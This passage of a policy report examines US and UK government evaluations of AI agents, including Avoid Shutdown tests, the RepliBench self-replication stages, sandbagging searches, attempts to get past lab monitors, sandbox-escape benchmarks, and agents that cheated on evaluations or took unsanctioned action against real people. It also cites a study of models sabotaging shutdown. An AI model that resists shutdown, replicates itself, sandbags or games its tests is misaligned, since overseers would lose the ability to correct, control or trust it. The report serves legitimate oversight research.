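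METR hoped that an agent that made very little progress on any of its tasks would be very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. This holds only if some of the tasks are hard, and METR asked mainly for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours. The British suite was much easier. UK AISI sorted its task families by how long a person with at least three years' experience would need, and most were "short", meaning under an hour. These included setting up a small web service, repairing a faulty Linux server and finding an answer in a collection of saved web pages.

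Only three task families would take a human an hour or more. In "Debug ML", which takes one to two hours, the agent must find out why a training run is producing a much worse model than expected. In "Data Deduplication", which takes six hours, it must write a fast program that removes duplicates from a dataset. Both are routine jobs at an AI developer, and they were the only two families in the machine-learning category. The third was "Copycat LLM API", in which the agent builds a fake version of Anthropic's programming interface that steals customers' access keys. The institutes classed this as software engineering, although it also tests for misuse.

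The American and British institutes gave indirect misuse as a reason for the tests, but none of the tasks asked an agent to build a model for cyberattacks or any other harmful purpose. The tasks measured only the general engineering skill that building such a model would require.

UK AISI scored most tasks as pass or fail. Debug ML and Data Deduplication gave partial credit, but an attempt counted as a success only if it reached about 80% of the available marks. This largely explains why Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine-learning tasks and 5% on the British ones. An agent that moderately improved a model earned a moderate score from US AISI and nothing from UK AISI. The agents could often make a model somewhat better, but they rarely finished a machine-learning job of an hour or more to a fixed standard.

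Sonnet's 5% score represents two successes in thirty attempts. It solved each of the two versions of Debug ML once in ten tries and never solved Data Deduplication, and UK AISI averaged the 10% and 0% success rates. In the December evaluation, o1 and Sonnet each succeeded once in thirty attempts, which the institutes reported as 2%. Sonnet's apparent fall from 5% to 2% therefore reflects one fewer success. The results show that success was rare, but they are too sparse to rank the models.

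UK AISI staff also read some of Sonnet's work. On Data Deduplication, Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, which tended to repeat themselves. But it never tested its program on a small part of the data or measured which steps were slow. More generally, it tended to try the first reasonable solution instead of running experiments to learn about the problem. This tendency is more informative about AI research skill than the 5%, because much of a researcher's work is designing small experiments and learning from them. The agents UK AISI tested in April 2024 had a similar weakness, in that they planned well but then did not check their work.

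On software engineering, Sonnet was slightly ahead of its predecessor, while o1 trailed Sonnet by 17 points. About seven of those points come from one family of tasks, "Bugged Tools", in which the agent has to notice when a tool is giving wrong results and work around it. Sonnet succeeded in 72% of attempts at these tasks and o1 in 24%. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools in general, so the gap may reflect an unfinished product more than weak programming ability. The institutes called o1's results "fairly strong" in view of these problems.

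### Avoid Shutdown

One family in the o1 report, "Avoid Shutdown", has an obvious connection to loss of control. UK AISI adapted it from METR. The agent has to make sure that a program writes a particular value to a file after the agent has been shut down. An adversary tries to prevent this, for example by stopping any program the agent started. In one version, the agent cannot see the adversary's code. The family has 28 variants, and a human expert needs five to thirty minutes.

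| Model | Success per attempt | Variants solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet | 21% | 71% |
| Previous Sonnet | 19% | 68% |
| o1 | 11% | 57% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 21% |

The success rate per attempt is more relevant to loss of control, because an AI system that tried and failed to survive a real shutdown would probably alert its operators and might not get nine more attempts. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant to misuse. Someone who writes malicious software also needs it to keep running when a defender tries to stop it, and can test it privately as often as necessary.

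The task measures capability, not propensity, because UK AISI told the agent to keep the program running. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, made the same distinction about METR's tasks, which tested whether a model could avoid a shutdown attempt when instructed to, not whether it would resist unprompted. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* later studied that tendency and found that, in more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

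Even as a test of capability, Avoid Shutdown covers only a small part of what loss of control would require. Only a short program that writes to a file survives, and the model that wrote it is no longer acting. To keep operating independently, a model would also need a copy of its own weights (the numbers that training produces), powerful chips to run them on, and a way to stop its operators from cutting off access. The adversary in the test is also much less resourceful than a company's security team. A high score would show that a model has one skill useful for evading control, and the low scores in 2024 showed that this skill was unreliable.

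The institutes listed Avoid Shutdown under software engineering without explaining why, and left it out of the public summary. The published software engineering averages, 50% for o1 and 67% for Sonnet, match the average of seven task families, including Avoid Shutdown. Without it, o1 would have scored 56% and Sonnet 75%. A model that got better at evading shutdown would therefore appear, from the published average, to have got better at software engineering.

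By December 2024, a government institute had tested a precursor of loss of control under a neutral technical heading. This is only a partial precedent for the United States, because UK AISI ran the test. The American institute jointly issued the report but did not run this part. UK AISI also did not need the neutral heading to justify the work, since its founding document had listed loss of control as a priority. Testing for a risk without naming it also had a drawback, since an official who saw only the average would not have known that any of the tests involved shutdown.

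### The limits the institutes acknowledged

Both technical reports include a warning against treating the results as a judgement on whether a model is safe to release. The institutes had brief access and limited resources, and they expected users to find ways of getting more out of the models later. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. With a larger budget they could have given the agents more attempts or better tools, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

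Other problems could have raised or lowered scores. In the November evaluation, the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which may have disadvantaged the OpenAI models. UK AISI did not make the intended number of attempts at some tasks, and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the agent. Its automatic scoring could also fail a good solution over a minor formatting error, and staff did not read every attempt. Many estimates of human working time came from informal trials.

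Some tasks were public, so a model might have seen the answers in training. When Huang and colleagues tested earlier models on MLAgentBench, success rates reached 100% on well-known older datasets but fell as low as 0% on recent competitions that may have appeared after the models were trained. Memorisation could explain this gap, but the newer competitions may also be harder. The institutes suggested comparing scores on public and private tasks to estimate the effect of prior exposure.

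The o1 results need the most caution. The institutes tested an early version that often called tools incorrectly or produced output in the wrong format. They rewrote prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests, but still thought a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The institutes therefore made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one OpenAI's customers were already using when the results came out.

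## American testing turns to security and national competition, 2025 to 2026

On 3 June 2025, six months after the o1 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn US AISI into CAISI and give it new instructions. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

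The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI, two of which could cover tests of software and AI research. One is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The other is to assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". CAISI is also to help write security standards, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, work with the defence and intelligence agencies, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The statement mentions neither AI research automation nor loss of control. The tasks have no basis in statute, although bills in Congress would provide one.

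The words "such as" leave the list of risks open. Commerce did not define "demonstrable", which ordinarily means able to be shown. A tester can show that a model writes a working attack on a web browser, but it is much harder to show that AI research will move too fast for the people overseeing it, because that depends on what a company does with the model over months. The October 2024 memorandum, with its open-ended "other risks", stayed in force until June 2026, so CAISI formally had both sets of instructions for a year.

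The competition task has no such qualifier. An official who wanted to know how well American and Chinese models do AI research could have run the test under that heading without naming any risk.

People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement welcoming the continuation of its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move "from safety to secure innovation", and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he upheld national-security standards while promising that they would not limit innovators. Continuity fairly describes the work on cyberattacks, but Carvao's reading better fits the later record on AI development. CAISI kept testing software skill, but the main published use of the results has been to measure how far Chinese models trail American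 ones.

Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order of September 2026 imposed the term "super intelligence". NIST then changed "AI" to "SI" throughout its description of the centre but kept the remit's passage on risks.

### What the Action Plan added

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It gave CAISI considerably more work but did not legally require the centre to do it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" when it assigns tasks to agencies. IFP sorted the centre's tasks under the plan and Lutnick's statement into four kinds: bringing AI experts into government, building evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and testing new models, and passing the findings on to agencies, industry and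 international standards bodies. The plan also gave CAISI a part in preparing for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes its instruction that NIST, "including CAISI", work with industry to bring AI into standards for incident response.

The tasks that IFP lists do not include automated AI research. The closest is collaborating with researchers on interpretability, adversarial robustness and control. "Control" usually means methods for keeping an AI system within limits even if it tries to get round them. IFP itself names automated AI research and development, along with biology and robotics, as an area where capabilities will grow and the government should be ready. But the core tests in its cheaper plan for the centre cover weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and backdoors.

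CAISI's small budget may partly explain why it left out tests of AI research. IFP puts the institute's operating budget at about $15 million a year and estimates that the full list of tasks would cost at least $84 million. IFP's cheaper plan would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. IFP set aside few staff for tests of general capability because companies already run them well. Tests of AI research are also among the more expensive, since each attempt can occupy specialised chips for hours and a useful comparison needs human experts to do the same task. CAISI had also been instructed to focus elsewhere, which gave it another good reason to leave them out.

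### Software skill as a measure of nations

In its first large comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against leading American models on 19 benchmarks. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models did significantly worse on both technical performance and value for money. The comparison already covered software engineering, since CAISI's later reports cite it for descriptions of two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and Breakpoint.

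On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering cyberattack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4's performance on these tests was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a much smaller gap, with V4 about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both roughly two months old.

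V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks. But it trailed by 14 points on a set of hacking puzzles, 17 on abstract reasoning and 16 on PortBench, a private software benchmark that CAISI wrote.

In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added software scores for another Chinese open-weight model and two newer American ones. The table combines the software results from both reports.

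| Model | Developer | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% |

SWE-Bench Verified closely resembles the clock-change repair. It has 489 real problems from 12 public code collections. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by seven points on this benchmark and by 34 points on PortBench.

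### What PortBench asks of an agent

In PortBench, the agent has to rewrite a working command-line tool, a program that people run by typing commands, in another programming language. If a hypothetical tool counted the words in a file and handled empty files, accented letters and a dozen optional settings, the new version would have to do the same. CAISI runs the new version on test cases that the agent has not seen and reports the highest percentage passed. A word counter that failed only on accented letters might score 90%.

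CAISI ran the agents in a standard loop and gave each a budget of a million "weighted tokens", a limit that makes the comparison fairer. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each token the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including what it rereads at each step, counts at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which one million were new, would have used 930,000 weighted tokens (300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000).

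This is a reasonable test of sustained, careful engineering, which AI developers need a lot of. But the original tool defines everything the new one should do, so the agent never has to choose experiments, as it would in the eight-hour training task. The nine American tasks of 2024 were modest, but each required the agent to make a machine-learning model better or faster. Neither of CAISI's 2026 reports with software scores lists a task of that kind. In its published work, the American centre has moved away from AI development and towards software in general.

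### How CAISI turns scores into months

A lag in months needs a single measure of ability that works for models tested on different tasks at different times. CAISI borrowed one from school examinations. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI uses the simplest version:

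**p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A model with ability 1 would solve a task of difficulty −1 about 88% of the time, since σ(2) = 0.88, and a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time, since σ(−1) = 0.27.

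The calculation starts from a large table of which models solved which tasks. For the DeepSeek V4 report, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then computes the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the table. A task that only the best models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI gives equal weight to the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain.

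CAISI then converts ability to a scale like chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 solves one time in ten.

Finally, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and draws a line through each country's frontier models, which it defines as those more capable than any earlier model from the same country. Suppose the American line stood at 700 on 1 January and rose by 50 points a month, and a Chinese model appeared on 1 December with a score of 850. The American line would have reached 850 on 1 April, so the Chinese model would be eight months behind.

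The statistical error in the real result is fairly small. CAISI gives V4's score as 800, plus or minus 28. If GPT-5 scored about the same, as CAISI's comparison implies, American models gained roughly 460 points in about eight months, or nearly 60 a month. An error of 28 points would then change the estimated lag by only about two weeks.

The choice of tests matters far more, as the gap between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight shows. In the V4 evaluation, cyberattack and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so two tests on which V4 did badly made up two-fifths of the weight. V4's cyber score of 32% was an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest. The formula also gives each model a single ability score across all subjects. If a model is strong in mathematics and weaker in software, that score falls between the two,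 and the lag in months describes neither skill well. The eight-month figure doesn't measure how far Chinese models trail in AI research, since none of the nine benchmarks tests that.

### Private tests and the price of tokens

The estimated lag depends partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench's hidden cases are fair, whether its tasks favour one developer's coding habits, or whether a few faulty tasks account for the gap. CAISI said in May that it planned to release a detailed description, which would help, but outsiders would need the tasks themselves to rerun the benchmark.

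CAISI argues for keeping tasks private because models may have seen public ones in training. Such exposure could explain why V4 did well on public software problems and poorly on private ones. The same gap would appear if PortBench were harder and V4's performance declined sooner on long tasks, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, among the American models, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by eight points on the public benchmark but by less than one point on PortBench.

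A related worry is that an evaluator could pick tests that make a rival look bad. CAISI has an institutional interest in the comparison, since its focus areas, as NIST (2026) presented them in March, include promoting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. CAISI answered that it had committed to the overall suite of benchmarks before it saw the results. That rules out picking tests afterwards but doesn't show that the suite was balanced.

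Other details count in CAISI's favour. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running V4 properly. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 on mathematics; scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also published findings unfavourable to American companies, including that V4 was often the cheaper model.

That cost comparison also has weaknesses. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly worse on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. Across seven benchmarks, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and it was cheaper on five. The figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they exclude the cost of failed attempts and probably lean towards easier tasks. CAISI also left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores, so the comparison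 omits the longest software jobs, where cost might matter most to a developer.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the kind of work. At the prices CAISI used, V4 cost more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and much less for text that the model had already read ($0.0145 against $0.075). A job with 100,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 of output would cost about 21 cents with V4 and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A long agent run with the same new input, two million tokens of rereading and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents with V4 and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Both estimates assume that the two models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do.

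### Cyberattack takes over

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was broad, but later published assessments of Chinese models were narrower. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

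Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed two weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes no software engineering test. The institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes estimated K3's place on the ability scale from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, in which the model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

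The GLM-5.3 assessment followed on 17 September and also concerned cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also found in their own tests that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass.

A score on writing browser attacks measures harm that a customer could do with the model. Officials can learn little from it about whether the same model could run a developer's experiments. The two abilities are still related, because writing an attack takes programming skill, and a model that improves at one will often improve at the other.

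Other groups have estimated a similar lag on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI estimated four to seven months in July. Both compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open-weight models at the time were Chinese, so the comparisons overlap heavily. They support CAISI's general picture of a gap of some months, but they don't test its finding on software.

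### The May 2026 agreements and what stays private

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they provide for testing before and after release, and for targeted research on AI capabilities and security. They build on earlier partnerships, presumably including the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. If so, the US government now has access to unreleased models from five of the largest developers. The announced terms are broad enough to allow tests of automated AI research but do not require them.

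The GLM-5.2 report shows that CAISI has the access and tools to measure software skill in restricted American models, and that it publishes at least some of the scores when it needs a comparison for a Chinese model. To find the full ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI tested them with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. It left in place the refusals trained into the models themselves. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of computer systems, so CAISI was testing a model that the general public could not use. The report does not date the tests, which may have come after that limited release.

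CAISI has not said whether it still tests unreleased American models on AI research. Its published benchmark lists contain no such task, and the GPT-5.5 system card named no outside evaluator for self-improvement. This is some evidence that the work lapsed, at least for that model, but not proof, because developers receive results privately and CAISI need not publish them. The full terms of the agreements and the list of models tested before release are also private.

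A presidential order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark with other agencies and use it to evaluate new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Tech Policy Press notes that the order keeps participation voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. Nothing public shows whether the benchmark includes AI research.

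CAISI's most recent public work on methods could still apply to automated AI research. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "SI-driven uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. Testers mostly measure uplift by giving novices a task in biology or hacking, with and without a model's help. The same design with AI engineers as subjects would measure how much a model speeds up AI research.

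## British testing of autonomy and AI research under a security remit, 2025 to 2026

Britain's institute also moved towards security in 2025, but it kept working openly on loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

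The change mainly affected the institute's work on society, one of its founding priorities, but UK AISI still studied political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. In March 2025, a month after the announcement, UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. By October 2026, it described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its listed tasks include evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing safeguards, alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and control. This wording does not limit the institute to harm that a person intends.

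The UK government also paid for research on the subject through the Alignment Project, a grant programme. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the project as a way to study "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control". By February 2026 the programme had chosen its first 60 projects and its funding had reached £27 million.

### RepliBench

In spring 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for much the same ability two years earlier. RepliBench's 20 evaluations test separate skills across four stages: getting a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on the new machines, and keeping the copy running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying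 computing power from a cloud provider. The Avoid Shutdown test of 2024 covered a small part of the last stage.

AISI released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing, in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had success rates above 60%.

UK AISI ran each task ten times per model and calculated the standard error from the variation in success rates between tasks. If the 11 rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error would be about 11 points (35 ÷ √11). An error of that size can't explain a rise from 5% to 60%, but it would make a gap of a few points between two models meaningless. The headline figure could also differ if it included the other nine evaluations.

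Results for each stage matter more for loss of control than the average does. UK AISI reported that in the third quarter of 2025 the five best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages and 30% of the time at each of the last two. Its average is 60%, but it completes all four stages in only about 7% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3), if the stages are independent and it has one try at each. Retries would improve its chances, but a real agent would also have to stay undetected, and every failure might alert someone.

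UK AISI's Trends Report defines self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". This describes a propensity, whereas RepliBench measures a capability, because the testers give the agent its tasks. UK AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to do so unprompted. In December 2025, it had no evidence that any model had tried.

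A person could also instruct a model to replicate, and then the model's own propensity to do so matters less. The first stage is hardly an obstacle for an open-weight model. At the end of 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so a replication skill that first appears in a closed model might reach open models within a year.

### AI research in the Trends Report

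The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 models. UK AISI does not identify the models or their developers in its charts, and it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It groups its autonomy tests into three kinds, which UK AISI plots as separate lines on one chart:

- **Basic precursor skills** are skills "upstream of hazardous capabilities". This is a narrower use of "precursor" than the usual one, which would include the other two kinds as precursors of loss of control.
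- **Simplified self-replication** covers AI systems copying themselves across computers.
- **Simplified AI R&D** relates to the risk of AI "dramatically increasing the rate of AI development".

Britain still had a named test category for AI research in 2025, while the American centre's published work was moving towards software in general. But UK AISI gives no figure for AI research in the text and does not discuss the trend. Its chapter on loss of control covers only self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In 2023 DSIT had placed AI systems that create more powerful ones under loss of control, but by 2025 the institute listed AI research separately, under "autonomy skills".

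Much more of the text is about software. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. These tasks were "well-scoped", meaning the agent knew what it had to produce, so they did not test its ability to choose what to research.

The institute also measured how much a better scaffold, the software around a model, can improve the model's performance. On SWE-bench, a public set of software repair tasks, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a basic setup, though the gap later narrowed. In a separate experiment on cyber tasks, UK AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised the same model's score by nearly ten percentage points. At one level of performance, the improved scaffold needed about 13%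 as many tokens as an ordinary one.

Both findings are relevant to automated AI research. An agent that could do those two weeks of work would make its own model more capable without a new training run. A test that measured only whether agents can train new models would miss this improvement.

UK AISI thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task) and does not always build a special scaffold or allow as much computing as a determined user might. It also warns that success in controlled tests may not carry over to real work, where cost, delay and awkward existing systems are obstacles.

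### What changed in 2026

UK AISI planned regular editions of the Trends Report but had not announced a second one on its blog by late October 2026. It published updates by topic, and most of its capability results concerned cyberattacks.

The clearest new trend is the growing length of the cyber tasks that models can finish unaided half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In December 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave a newer estimate. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Shortening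 the doubling time from eight months to five raises the yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.3-fold.

Some of this acceleration may come from how testers run the models. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing budget changed both its measured capability and "how fast the frontier appears to move". A trend that combines tests with different budgets could therefore be misleading. The cyber figures are only indirect evidence about AI research, though UK AISI noted in the Trends Report that doubling times in other domains were similar.

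In work from October 2026, UK AISI tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers of such tools restrict who can use them, and the institute wanted to know how well those restrictions would protect the tools. Keeping a tool behind a login gives much less protection if an agent can rebuild it from the paper that describes it. This comes close to the indirect misuse that the American and British institutes had described in 2024, though their joint evaluations that year included no task of this kind.

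On the same day, UK AISI published a study of another protection, removing dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model. The study found the method effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Fine-tuning takes engineering skill, which a coding agent might supply to someone who lacks it. Both studies treat AI development skill as a route to biological misuse, a risk that doesn't require a model to act against its user's wishes.

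### What models do unasked

UK AISI also tested propensity, which the American centre's published remit doesn't mention. For the Trends Report, it searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, although a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. This is limited reassurance, because the search relied on models' written reasoning. Models can sandbag when told to, and UK AISI found its detection methods less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

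In April 2026 the institute published an update on its methods for testing models' propensity to sabotage AI safety research. An agent that is very good at research engineering and willing to weaken a safety experiment is more dangerous than its engineering score alone would indicate. UK AISI also tried to get past the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their internal agents, and built a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the isolated computers testers run them on.

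By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Tests of AI research are probably vulnerable to cheating too, at least where the agent can edit the scoring script.

In the most serious case, UK AISI disclosed in the third quarter of 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services the target relies on). In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

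These findings make the December 2025 statement about spontaneous behaviour look dated, though neither case involved self-replication or sandbagging. The agents in the incident were already working on a hacking exercise, which probably made an attack more likely than in ordinary engineering. But the incident shows that a model can go beyond its instructions in a government test and affect people outside the test.

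### The primer of November 2026

AISI returned to the subject of automated AI research on 30 November 2026, when it published its *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI. The institute defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

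UK AISI describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation of this process, with no human intervention needed. It considers it uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

A company could leave all the research to AI systems and still inspect the results, restrict the systems' access and stop the work, so full automation in this sense does not by itself mean loss of control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham used a stronger definition when he spoke to a parliamentary committee on the day the primer came out, equating recursive self-improvement with "systems that could build themselves without human control" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His definition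 includes loss of control, whereas the primer's treats it as something automation might lead to, which allows officials to ask how likely it is.

The primer describes three ways automated research could lead to harm, the first of which is misuse. If AI research speeds up, "dual-use" capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, will arrive sooner, including those needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse. This risk exists even if the AI is not self-directed and the company keeps control of it.

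The second is that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test protections. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in 24 months at the present pace, and a good safeguard against it takes 18 months to build. The safeguard would be ready six months early. If automation doubles the pace of capability research but not safeguard work, the capability arrives after 12 months, six months before the safeguard is ready. AI might speed up safeguard work too, so the outcome depends on which speeds up more.

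The third is that people are playing a smaller role. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. A model that filters the training data and writes the grading programs for its successor could pass on an error or an unwanted tendency, and fewer people would be there to notice. UK AISI considers it possible in principle that AI systems will eventually develop their successors almost entirely by themselves.

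In a letter that Burnham quoted to the committee, the institute's directors wrote that it believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, but reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was already accelerating development. Burnham added that full self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

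UK AISI intends the primer to cover actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. The same day, the government asked companies to be open about what they know, report incidents quickly and work with the institute on new standards, and it offered them independent evaluation of their models. Burnham's proposals for international agreement also include systems that people can monitor and interrupt, and checks by independent experts, who he suggested might work inside the laboratories.

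The primer's account of current practice suggests that officials would need to know what share of a company's experiments agents now run, how much faster the next model is arriving as a result, and whether people still judge the results carefully. A benchmark can show that an agent is able to run an experiment, but it does not measure any of these things. Developers hold most of this evidence, so an expert working inside a laboratory could collect it, but an outside tester with access only to a finished model could not.

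### Agent tests in the international network

UK AISI also tests agents jointly with other governments' institutes. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like UK AISI, it has since dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In July 2025, UK AISI published an account of a joint exercise that was mainly about improving methods for testing agents. The domains it named were leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and did not include automated AI research.

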